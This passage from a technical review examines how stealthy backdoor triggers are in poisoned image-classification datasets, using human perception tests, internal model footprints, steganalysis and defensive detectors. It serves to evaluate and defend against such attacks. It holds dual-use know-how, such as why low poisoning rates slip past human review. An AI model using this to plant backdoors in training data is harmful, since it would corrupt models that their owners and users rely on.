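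| Trigger | Wrong on poisoned images | Wrong on clean images | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 2.9 |
| Blended picture | 1.4% | 10.1% | 3.5 |
| Stripes | 2.7% | 2.6% | 3.9 |
| Reflection | 2.3% | 13.1% | 3.1 |
| Warp (*WaNet*) | 38.6% | 17.4% | 1.2 |

The last column is the sensitivity index d′ ("d-prime"), calculated from the other two. It accounts for differences in how readily people call an image poisoned. Someone who flags 90% of all images without looking would miss only 10% of the poisoned ones, which would make even an invisible trigger seem obvious.

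To separate what people can see from how readily they flag, d′ combines two rates. The hit rate $H$ is the share of poisoned images that people flag, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of clean images that they flag. The underlying model assumes that each image gives an impression of oddness, and that people flag it when the impression exceeds some cut-off. Impressions of clean images follow a bell curve, and those of poisoned images follow another of the same width, shifted towards "odd". The size of the shift, in standard deviations, is

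$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84) \approx 1$. If people flag clean and poisoned images equally often, d′ is 0, however many they flag.

The warp has a hit rate of 1 − 0.386 = 0.614 and a false-alarm rate of 0.174, so d′ = 0.29 − (−0.94) ≈ 1.2. The patch has a hit rate of 0.913 and a false-alarm rate of 0.061, so d′ = 1.36 − (−1.55) ≈ 2.9.

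The warp was therefore much harder to detect than the patch, but trained testers did detect it, flagging 61.4% of poisoned images and only 17.4% of clean ones. Nguyen and Tran describe the 38.6% that testers missed as "not far away" from the 50% expected from random selection. But a tester who flagged 17.4% of all images at random would have missed about 82.6% of the poisoned ones.

This result is unlikely to be due to chance. If all 2,000 answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the warp's d′ would be about 1.1 to 1.35. The answers weren't fully independent, because the same 40 people judged the same 50 images. But even if all 40 people had answered identically, leaving only 50 independent answers, the interval would be roughly 0.5 to 2.0, which is well above zero.

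The test may have made the warp easier to spot than it would be in practice. The two poisoned signs that people caught most often were a circle that wasn't quite round and a sign with a slightly curved edge. People know what shape a road sign should be, but a slightly warped picture of a bird still looks normal. The testers also saw the clean and poisoned versions of every sign within the same set of 50, so they could compare them from memory.

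In *LIRA*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021) repeated this test for an attack that limits each pixel's change to 0.005, or little more than one grey level. People flagged 39.2% of the poisoned images and 40.0% of the clean ones, so d′ is about −0.02. This is good evidence that the testers couldn't see the trigger, and it fits the finding that people mostly miss adversarial noise of one or two grey levels.

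The comparison with other attacks is weaker. Doan and colleagues report exactly the same rates as Nguyen and Tran for the patch, the blended picture, the reflection and the warp, so they probably copied those rates. If so, the new trigger was judged by different people from the other four, and there is no evidence that those people would have caught a patch.

### Picking one image out of five

Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, tested a trigger hidden in pictures from an image generator used to enlarge small training sets. The attack changes the compressed representation from which the generator produces each picture. It caps the change to that representation, not to the pixels, so the cap provides no pixel norm. The claim that the trigger is invisible rests mainly on a human test.

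Twenty people who had been briefed on typical triggers tried to pick the one poisoned image from groups of five, with 200 groups from each of three datasets. They were wrong 80.78% of the time on small CIFAR-10 images, 80.43% on ImageNet photographs and 79.45% on photographs of cars. The average was 80.2%, close to the 80% error rate expected from random guessing.

Xiang, Zhao and colleagues call this statistically indistinguishable from guessing, but give no confidence interval. Calculating one requires the number of judgements, and the paper doesn't state how many groups each person saw. Each of the 20 people probably judged all 200 groups in each dataset, making 12,000 judgements, because the published rates match 3,231, 3,217 and 3,178 wrong answers out of 4,000. None of the rates is a multiple of 0.5%, as each would be if the people had divided the groups among themselves.

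With a share $p$ of wrong answers among $n$ independent judgements, the 95% interval is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For $p$ = 0.802 and $n$ = 12,000, the interval is 79.5% to 80.9%. This is probably too narrow because 20 people judged each group, and many of them could pick the same poisoned image if it looked unusually odd. In the extreme case where all 20 always agreed, there would be only 600 independent judgements, and the interval would be 77.0% to 83.4%. Both intervals include 80%.

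An interval around chance limits how well people did on average, but it doesn't rule out that some of them could see the trigger. Under the bell-curve model, someone choosing the oddest of five images with a d′ of 0.13 would be wrong about 77% of the time. The average sensitivity was therefore probably no higher than that, far below the 1.2 for the warp. If 19 participants guessed and one more was right 40% of the time, the average fooling rate would fall only from 80% to 79%.

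Xiang, Zhao and colleagues say they followed the *WaNet* protocol, but they changed the question, so their 80% can't be compared directly with the warp's 28% over all images. With the same d′ of 1.2, people picking one image out of five would be wrong about 43% of the time, so the warp would seem stealthier in this format even though people could see it just as well.

Inspectors who have to pick the poisoned image from a pair will be right about half the time if they only guess. A similarity rating, such as the 1-to-5 scale that Fezza and colleagues used, has no chance level, so the test needs some pairs of identical images to show what score people give when nothing has changed.

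### Careless answers look like stealth

In a five-image test, someone who clicks at random will be wrong 80% of the time, however visible the trigger is. To distinguish random clicking from triggers that are hard to see, the same participants also need to judge some triggers that are easy to see. Nguyen and Tran's participants caught more than 90% of the patches, which serves as this check if the same people judged every trigger. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues report no such check, so their result holds only if the participants tried.

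In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) first tried to run a large study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They paid $0.50 for each of 200 questionnaires and accepted only workers with approval rates above 95%. Each questionnaire included two pairs of identical images and two pairs of completely different ones. The workers called about half of each kind "different", so the researchers abandoned the study and recruited computer science students instead.

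*Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) used Mechanical Turk workers to judge altered faces. For two attacks, detection was no better than guessing at a limit of 12 grey levels and about 60% at 16. Random answers from some workers would also pull these rates towards 50%, though the workers may well have been careful, and the rise at 16 suggests that some were.

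### With and without the original

Liu and colleagues collected 1,526 questionnaires with about 30,000 judgements. They tested 20 attacks, half of them backdoor attacks, on six datasets. One group of students saw each altered image beside its original and said whether the two looked identical. A second group saw single images after three clean examples from the same dataset, and a third saw single images with no examples. The table shows the share of images, or pairs, that each group flagged.

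| Images | Original alongside | Three clean examples | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All altered images, average | 75.9% | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| Warp (*WaNet*) | 28.5% | 17.8% | 32.6% |
| Square patch | 98.9% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| Clean images | 5.2% | 12.5% | 23.7% |

People who had seen no clean examples flagged more of the altered images than people who had, but they also flagged clean images nearly twice as often. Calculated from the average rates, d′, which measures how well people distinguished altered images from clean ones, is about 1.2 without examples and 1.5 with them. This suggests that inspectors unfamiliar with a dataset are easier to fool, although Liu and colleagues take the higher detection rate as evidence against that idea.

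The same calculation for the warp gives a d′ of about 0.2 with clean examples and 0.3 without them, compared with 1.2 in Nguyen and Tran's test. One likely reason is that these students had no training specific to the warp and might meet any of 20 attacks, while Nguyen and Tran's testers knew to look for bent edges. The figures are approximate because the false-alarm rates come from all six datasets, and clean images look much odder in some than in others. Without references, students flagged 48.8% of the clean images in MNIST-M, which puts handwritten digits on patches of photographs, but fewer than 5.5% of clean ImageNet photographs.

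Liu and colleagues also tested whether computed measures predict which attacks people catch. They ranked the attacks, in 23 different settings, by each measure and by the share of altered images that people flagged, then correlated the rankings:

| Measure | Original alongside | Three clean examples | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| L2 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| L-infinity | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
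| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

L2 is a good measure of what inspectors notice when they can see the original image, but a much worse one when they can't, because they can then only judge whether the picture looks normal. An Instagram-style colour filter, for example, changes almost every pixel, and people flagged the filtered image 98.6% of the time when it was shown beside the original but less than 40% of the time alone.

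Norms did better among attacks that spread noise over the whole picture. With clean examples for reference, the correlation for these attacks was 0.78 for L1 and 0.75 for L2, but only 0.05 for L-infinity. Many of the noise attacks had the same L-infinity limit of 8 grey levels, so their L-infinity norms barely differed.

### Reviewing a sample of 200 images

Suppose a reviewer looks at 200 images, two of which (1%) carry the warp. At the rates from Nguyen and Tran's test, the reviewer would flag about 1.2 poisoned images (2 × 0.614) and 34 clean ones (198 × 0.174), so only about one flagged image in 29 would be poisoned. With patches, the reviewer would flag about 1.8 poisoned images and 12 clean ones, so about one flagged image in eight would be poisoned.

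Deleting every flagged image would remove 17% of the dataset's clean images and leave about 0.5% of the remaining images poisoned. That could still be enough for an attack, since Tajalli and colleagues found that the warp worked 87.9% of the time on Tiny-ImageNet with 0.3% of the images poisoned. This calculation is based only on what people see in the picture, so a reviewer may catch more if the attacker has also changed the labels.

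A small sample may also miss the poisoned images altogether. If a share $r$ of a large dataset is poisoned and the reviewer catches a share $H$ of the poisoned images, the chance of catching at least one in a random sample of 200 is

$$1 - (1 - rH)^{200}$$

The table includes the two poisoning rates that Tajalli and colleagues used most, 0.3% and 5%.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images expected in sample | Chance of catching a warp | Chance of catching a patch |
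|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.6 | 31% | 42% |
| 1% | 2 | 71% | 84% |
| 5% | 10 | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, more than half of such samples contain no poisoned image, so the reviewer often misses even a visible patch. Here the attacker gains more by poisoning few images than by hiding the trigger well.

These figures are for a reviewer who performs like Nguyen and Tran's testers, who saw equal numbers of poisoned and clean images. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and security officers show the same tendency.

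We can't apply that factor of four to the warp's 38.6% miss rate, because the result would exceed 100%. But we can calculate what would happen if the reviewer saw equally well but became more reluctant to flag images. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse the effect as this kind of shift in the cut-off. Suppose the reviewer now flags only 2% of clean images. With d′ still at 1.2, the hit rate drops from 61% to about 20%. In the sample of 200, the reviewer would flag about four clean images and, on average, 0.4 of the two poisoned ones.

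Practice with frequent targets may help inspectors. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, one set of experiments tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people whether they were right, but it also increased false alarms. These experiments had people search cluttered scenes for known objects, so the effect may differ for someone judging whether a whole picture looks odd.

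### What a sound test controls

A test of visual stealthiness should measure false alarms as well as misses, include some obvious triggers, and use a realistic share of poisoned images. Several other choices can also change the result:

- **Screen and zoom.** Enlarging a 32 × 32 picture makes a small bend easier to see, while shrinking a photograph can blend a fine chessboard into grey. Liu and colleagues enlarged small images to four times their original size and shrank ImageNet photographs to 200 × 200 pixels. Nguyen and Tran don't state the screen, the zoom or the viewing time, so nobody can reproduce their viewing conditions exactly.
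- **Viewing time.** Students in Liu and colleagues' study typically spent about 4.6 seconds on each pair and 3.3 seconds on each single image when they had clean examples. A curator in a hurry may spend less than a second. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* describes an experiment that deliberately restricted exposure to make people misclassify more images, so a short enough glance could make many triggers seem invisible.
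- **Briefing.** Showing people the exact trigger in advance tests whether a forewarned inspector can find it. A curator who doesn't know which attack to expect is closer to the students in Liu and colleagues' study. Testing both kinds of participant would show how much the attack depends on surprise.
- **Access to originals.** A side-by-side test suits an owner who has kept a trusted copy of the dataset. For anyone else, people should see single images, and no participant should see both the clean and the poisoned version of the same picture.
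- **Image size and content.** Liu and colleagues found that small patches, blends and warps were harder to notice in ImageNet photographs than in smaller images. Complex content also hid noise, while computer-made digits on simple backgrounds exposed almost every attack. A result for one dataset therefore doesn't establish stealth on another.
- **Artefacts in generated images.** Xiang, Zhao and colleagues point out that flaws in generated pictures make triggers harder to identify. They don't say whether the clean images in their test were also generated. They should be, since otherwise people could pick out the poisoned image by its generator flaws without seeing the trigger. But if the generated images are poor, the test may show only that the flaws hide the trigger, and the result wouldn't carry over to ordinary photographs.
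- **Choice of examples.** In the face-recognition study, changes seemed easier to see on brightly lit faces with a lot of visible skin. Researchers should draw test images at random, as Nguyen and Tran did, and use enough of them. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues invite readers to try five groups themselves, but a reader who guessed would get at least three right about 6% of the time.

The inspection also has to use the version of the trigger that the inspector would see in practice. Some attacks, such as Narcissus, use a stronger trigger at test time than in training, so inspecting only the training images can't show whether an operator would notice the trigger at test time.

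## What pixel-level invisibility leaves exposed

A backdoored network has to distinguish triggered images from clean ones in order to mislabel them, so it can detect any trigger that works, even one that people can't see. Other software may also find the difference in the image, in the network's response to the image, or in the network's weights. Tajalli and colleagues measured traces in all three places and call them footprints.

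### Measuring a backdoor inside the model

The experiments covered ten attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette. Nine attacks ran at two poisoning rates each. The tenth, DFBA, edits a model that is already trained, so it has no poisoning rate. This gave 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate. The main comparison used ResNet18, with smaller checks on VGG16 and a small vision transformer. Pixel norms and similarity scores measured how much each attack changed the image.

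The features of an image are the numbers that a network computes for it just before choosing a label. ResNet18 produces 512 of them. If the network handles poisoned images differently from clean ones, their features may form a separate cluster. The silhouette score measures how separate it is. For each image, let $a$ be the average distance to the other images in its own group (clean or poisoned), and $b$ the average distance to the images in the other group. The image's score is

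$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

The average is close to 1 when the groups are far apart and about 0 when they overlap completely. Tajalli and colleagues calculate it on a two-dimensional map of the features, which keeps similar images together but distorts distances.

BppAttack, which reduces the number of colours in an image, makes a change with less than a fifth of the L2 norm of the *BadNets* patch. Yet on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training images poisoned, its poisoned images stood out inside the network almost as clearly, with a silhouette score of 0.500 compared with 0.507 for the patch.

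One measure of the weights is the upper bound on the channel Lipschitz constant (UCLC). Each channel in a convolutional network multiplies its inputs by a small grid of weights and adds up the results. UCLC is an upper limit on how much a channel can amplify a change in its input. If it is 6, an input change with an L2 norm of 0.1 can alter the channel's output by at most 0.6. A very high value may indicate a channel that turns a small trigger into a large effect.

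The clean ResNet18 had a UCLC of 6.1 on CIFAR-10. BppAttack raised it to 9.4 and DFBA to 17.8, while Grond, an attack designed to leave little trace in the weights, had a UCLC of 3.6. The patch had a UCLC of 6.6, but such a small difference from the clean network means little, because UCLC typically varied by about 17% when the researchers retrained the same attack from a different random start.

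### How far the measures agree

If stealth were a single property, an attack that ranked well on one measure would rank well on the others. Tajalli and colleagues tested this with rank correlations between the measures. They set up every measure so that a higher value meant a larger footprint. The table gives the average correlation within each dataset, then the average over all datasets with its 95% confidence interval.

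| Measures compared | Within datasets | All datasets together |
|---|---|---|
| Image with image | 0.69 | 0.66 (0.43 to 0.80) |
| Features with features | 0.61 | 0.57 (0.42 to 0.65) |
| Weights with weights | 0.50 | 0.27 (−0.04 to 0.52) |
| Image with features | −0.09 | −0.11 (−0.41 to 0.24) |
| Image with weights | −0.28 | −0.24 (−0.41 to 0.07) |
| Features with weights | 0.42 | 0.35 (0.20 to 0.49) |

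Measures of the image mostly agree with each other but are almost uncorrelated with measures of the features. Their negative correlation with measures of the weights is less certain, since its interval includes zero. The intervals are wide because they account for the 76 combinations coming from only ten attacks.

Some of the agreement between measures of the same place is automatic. For example, PSNR is calculated from mean squared error, so the two always agree. Across all datasets combined, measures of the same place had an average correlation 0.50 higher than measures of different places. Leaving out three derived measures reduced this gap to 0.35, with an interval of 0.09 to 0.52, so the main finding still holds.

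The next table shows how each attack ranked on average. On this scale, 0 is the smallest footprint and 1 the largest.

| Attack | Image | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DFBA | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Warp (*WaNet*) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Patch (*BadNets*) | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Grond | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Blended pattern | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
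| Adap-Blend | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| DFST | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Narcissus | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

BppAttack left the smallest footprint in the image, Adap-Patch in the features and Grond in the weights. The four attacks that changed the image least on this scale left the four largest footprints in the weights. Ranking the ten attacks by these averages gives a correlation of −0.75 between image and weight footprints, much stronger than the −0.28 for individual measures. But the researchers picked the attacks to represent different designs, so another ten might give a weaker correlation.

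A likely reason for the pattern is that a trigger has to shift the network's scores far enough to change the label, so the less it changes the pixels, the more the network has to amplify that change. The strongest link between an image measure and an internal one fits this explanation. The L1 norm correlates negatively with a new measure called TUP, with an interval of −0.80 to −0.47. TUP divides each channel's response to the trigger by the response in a clean network, then multiplies the ratio by the channel's UCLC. Some of this link is built into the measure, though, because a clean network barely responds to a faint trigger, which makes the ratio large.

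The comparison across all three places holds only for ResNet18. On CIFAR-10, the order of the attacks' feature footprints on VGG16 was similar to that on ResNet18, but the order on the vision transformer matched much less, partly because some attacks failed on it. Weight measures are available for only three attacks on VGG16 and for none on the transformer, which has no convolutional channels.

### Failed attacks also leave small footprints

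If a network never learns the backdoor, it handles triggered images much like clean ones, so there is little to find in its features or weights. On Tiny-ImageNet, for example, BppAttack worked at a poisoning rate of 5% but almost completely failed at 0.3%. One measure of the distance between clean and triggered features was 1.36 at 5% and 0.049 at 0.3%. Someone who saw only the smaller distance might think the attack was extremely stealthy.

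Tajalli and colleagues therefore repeated their ranking without the attacks that succeeded less than 60% of the time, and again with a cut-off of 80%. The same three attacks came first. But at 80%, Adap-Patch and Grond each had only one combination left, so the researchers retrained both attacks in those settings 14 more times, and their footprints stayed small on most measures.

Adap-Patch's first place is still doubtful. Its one remaining combination is CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, where Narcissus succeeded more often and had a slightly smaller footprint on all three feature measures. Adap-Patch ranks higher because the ranking averages Narcissus over five settings, including some where Narcissus had a larger footprint. But Narcissus isn't stealthy everywhere, since it has the largest image footprint of the ten attacks.

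Attacks that left only small traces in the features and weights usually had lower success rates. Keeping the pixel changes small had almost no effect on success, as BppAttack and DFBA combined very small changes with success rates close to 100% in some settings. A small pixel change is therefore the easiest kind of stealth to achieve, at least when the attacker can poison enough images or edit the model directly.

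### What the researchers recommend reporting

Tajalli and colleagues advise researchers to report success rates together with stealth, and to specify whether the stealth they claim is in the image, the features or the weights, or against particular defences. They say researchers who claim stealth in general should give at least one measure each for the image, the features and the weights. They suggest using both a pixel measure and a perceptual one for the image, and, for the weights, measuring how strongly channels respond to the trigger and how much those channels influence the output. They also warn that attackers could optimise against any fixed set of measures.

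A large footprint doesn't mean a defender would find the backdoor. Nearly all these measures require the trigger or a list of the poisoned images, which a defender usually lacks. Only UCLC needs just the weights. The researchers compared the footprints with the results of ten defences on two datasets. Each kind of footprint was most closely related to the results of defences that examine the same place, but none predicted the results of every defence.

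### Why software can find a change that people miss

Li and colleagues, for example, used text hidden in the lowest-order bits of an image as a trigger. They acknowledge that this change, though invisible to people, "leaves traces detectable by software".

Overwriting the last bit of a pixel value can only swap it with a fixed partner. For example, 134 and 135 can turn into each other, as can 136 and 137, but 135 can never become 136. *Detection of LSB Steganography via Sample Pair Analysis* (Dumitrescu, Wu and Wang, 2003) showed how this upsets a balance found in ordinary photographs. When neighbouring pixel values differ by one, the even value is the larger one about half the time, because nothing in the scene depends on whether a number is odd or even.

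Suppose a photograph has 400 pairs of neighbouring pixels with equal values, 600 pairs that differ by one, 400 that differ by two and 200 that differ by three. In 300 of the pairs that differ by one, the larger value is odd, as in 134 and 135. In the other 300, it is even, as in 135 and 136. Someone then replaces the least significant bit of every pixel with a random bit.

- In 700 pairs, both values come from the same partnership: the 400 equal pairs, and the 300 like 134 and 135. After the replacement, about half of these are equal. In the other half, 350 pairs, the values differ by one and the odd value is larger.
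- In 800 pairs, the values come from adjacent partnerships, such as 134/135 and 136/137. These are the 300 pairs like 135 and 136, the 400 that differ by two, and half of those that differ by three. Each now takes one of four equally likely combinations. Only one of the four has a difference of one, and in that one the even value is larger. This gives about 200 pairs.

The counts have changed from 300 and 300 to 350 and 200, although no value has moved by more than one grey level. A program can count these pairs without the clean original, whereas a pixel norm requires it. A shorter message changes the balance less, so the size of the change can also be used to estimate the message's length.

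Fridrich, Goljan and Du had already developed a related test in *Reliable Detection of LSB Steganography in Color and Grayscale Images* (2001). On a greyscale photograph of 384 × 256 pixels, their estimate of the share of altered pixels was almost always within one percentage point of the true value. They found the method less accurate on small or noisy images, and judged messages shorter than about 0.005 bits per pixel undetectable. For a CIFAR-10 image, that limit would be about 5 bits, less than a single character. Li and colleagues mostly hid 500 characters, or 4,000 bits. Estimates would be less precise on a CIFAR-10 image because it has far fewer pixels than the test photograph, but the message is also very large relative to the image.

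Software can also compare the images in a training set with each other. A text of 500 characters fills all 3,072 last bits of a CIFAR-10 image, so if every poisoned image carries the same text, they all have identical last bits. Two unrelated clean images would match in about half of them. A simple comparison of these bits would therefore pick out the whole poisoned group, even though a person looking through the pictures would notice nothing.

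Software can also find a faint pattern by combining evidence from many pixels. For example, a chessboard trigger might raise and lower alternate pixels in one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image by one grey level. Software can test for this pattern by flipping the sign of the values at the lowered pixels and then averaging all 1,024 values. The pattern adds one grey level to this average. If the rest of the image were random noise with a standard deviation of 8 grey levels, the noise's contribution to the average would have a standard deviation of 8 / √1,024 = 0.25. The pattern would then stand out by four standard deviations, although it is much fainter than the noise at any single pixel.

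The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, measures how strongly an image contains each of a set of patterns, from smooth to fine. Photographs consist mostly of smooth patterns, so even a little extra fine detail can stand out in these measurements. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, found such detail in images with every trigger they examined. They then trained a detector on clean images and on copies altered with random blocks, noise, shadows and blends, using none of the actual triggers.

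Across three datasets, the detector caught 98.5% of triggered images on average. One CIFAR-10 trigger was an optimised pattern with a limited L2 norm. The detector caught 99.99% of images containing it, while a detector that saw the raw pixels caught 56.46%. Limiting the norm kept the change to each pixel small but didn't make the trigger resemble the natural detail of a photograph.

The published accuracy implies that the detector also flagged about 2.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images. In a training set of 50,000 images with 150 poisoned, it would flag nearly all the poisoned ones and about 1,140 clean ones, so only about one flagged image in nine would be poisoned. The detector also needs suitable clean images to learn from. When Zeng and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 and used it unchanged on traffic signs, it flagged about 63% of the clean signs. These results cover the triggers of 2021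 and don't show how well the detector would do on newer ones.

### Visible triggers that look as if they belong

An attacker can also try to pass inspection with a visible trigger that people have no reason to question. Wang and colleagues point out that most attack papers equate stealth with a small difference from the original image, although nobody compares the two during an attack. They use an image generator to add objects, such as a harness on a dog, that only have to look natural.

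Adding a harness is a large change by any pixel norm. Suppose it covers 5% of a 224 × 224 colour picture and changes each value there by 0.3. The L2 norm is then about 26 and the PSNR about 23.5 dB. Lin and colleagues set a minimum PSNR of 30 dB for their triggers, which allows less than half that L2 norm.

Wang and colleagues explained the attack to 40 people, then showed them ten pictures of dogs with an inserted harness mixed with ten of dogs with a real one. They asked which pictures were poisoned, which gave 800 answers. The participants were wrong about 58.5% of the inserted harnesses and 44.0% of the real ones, or 51.3% overall, compared with 50% for guessing. They flagged real harnesses slightly more often than inserted ones (sensitivity index d′ ≈ −0.06), so there is no sign that they could tell the two apart.

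The test used only 20 pictures and one kind of object, so it can't show how often inserted objects pass inspection in general. If everyone had answered differently on one picture, the error rate for that picture's group would have moved by ten percentage points.

Wang and colleagues also tested several earlier triggers, with these results:

| Trigger | Wrong on poisoned images | Wrong on clean images | d′ |
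|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted harness | 58.5% | 44.0% | −0.1 |
| Warp (*WaNet*) | 42.3% | 28.5% | 0.8 |
| Fewer colours (BppAttack) | 13.8% | 29.0% | 1.6 |
| Blended picture | 2.0% | 1.8% | 4.2 |

The comparison is not quite fair, because the clean pictures for the harness all contained a matching object, while those for the other triggers contained nothing similar. A fair test of visibility would compare pictures of dogs without a harness to pictures with one inserted, and people would spot the harness immediately. But that would be the wrong test of stealth, because a curator has no reason to delete a picture of a dog in a harness.

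BppAttack did worse than the warp here, although Tajalli and colleagues found that it changed the image the least. The two teams may have used different numbers of colours, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they are another reason not to treat a small change to the image as proof that people will miss a trigger.

A real object can activate the backdoor too. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the network gave the attacker's label to 61% of 100 photographs that contained a real harness. In face verification, a real bandana worked 91.6% of the time. Nobody edited these pictures, so there is no clean original to subtract and no pixel norm that could show whether the trigger is stealthy.

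Plausible triggers also have weaknesses. Wang and colleagues relabelled their poisoned images, so a curator who knew dog breeds could spot the wrong labels even without suspecting the harness. The object also has to suit the scene. When they used a red flower as the trigger in a dataset of animals and vehicles, it looked out of place on some of the vehicles. And because real harnesses activate the backdoor, the network would probably mislabel many innocent photographs of dogs wearing one, and these errors could lead an operator to the cause.

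An object that looks natural to people may still be obvious to software. Zeng and colleagues' detector caught 99.6% of CIFAR-10 images in which the trigger was a picture of an ordinary object, partly because pasting an object creates abrupt edges. It also caught every face with features drawn by an older kind of image generator. Zeng and colleagues didn't test the newer generators that Wang and colleagues used.

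A defender can also find a trigger by its effect on the model's output, whatever the trigger looks like. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents a program that divides an incoming image into regions, paints over one at a time and reruns the classifier. If covering a small region changes the label, the program flags that region and keeps it covered. It skips large regions, because covering the main object would change the label even in a clean model. In the best case, this reduced the attack success rate to 1.16%. The program needs neither the clean original nor access to the model's internals, so it could in principle be used on a real harness as well as an inserted one.
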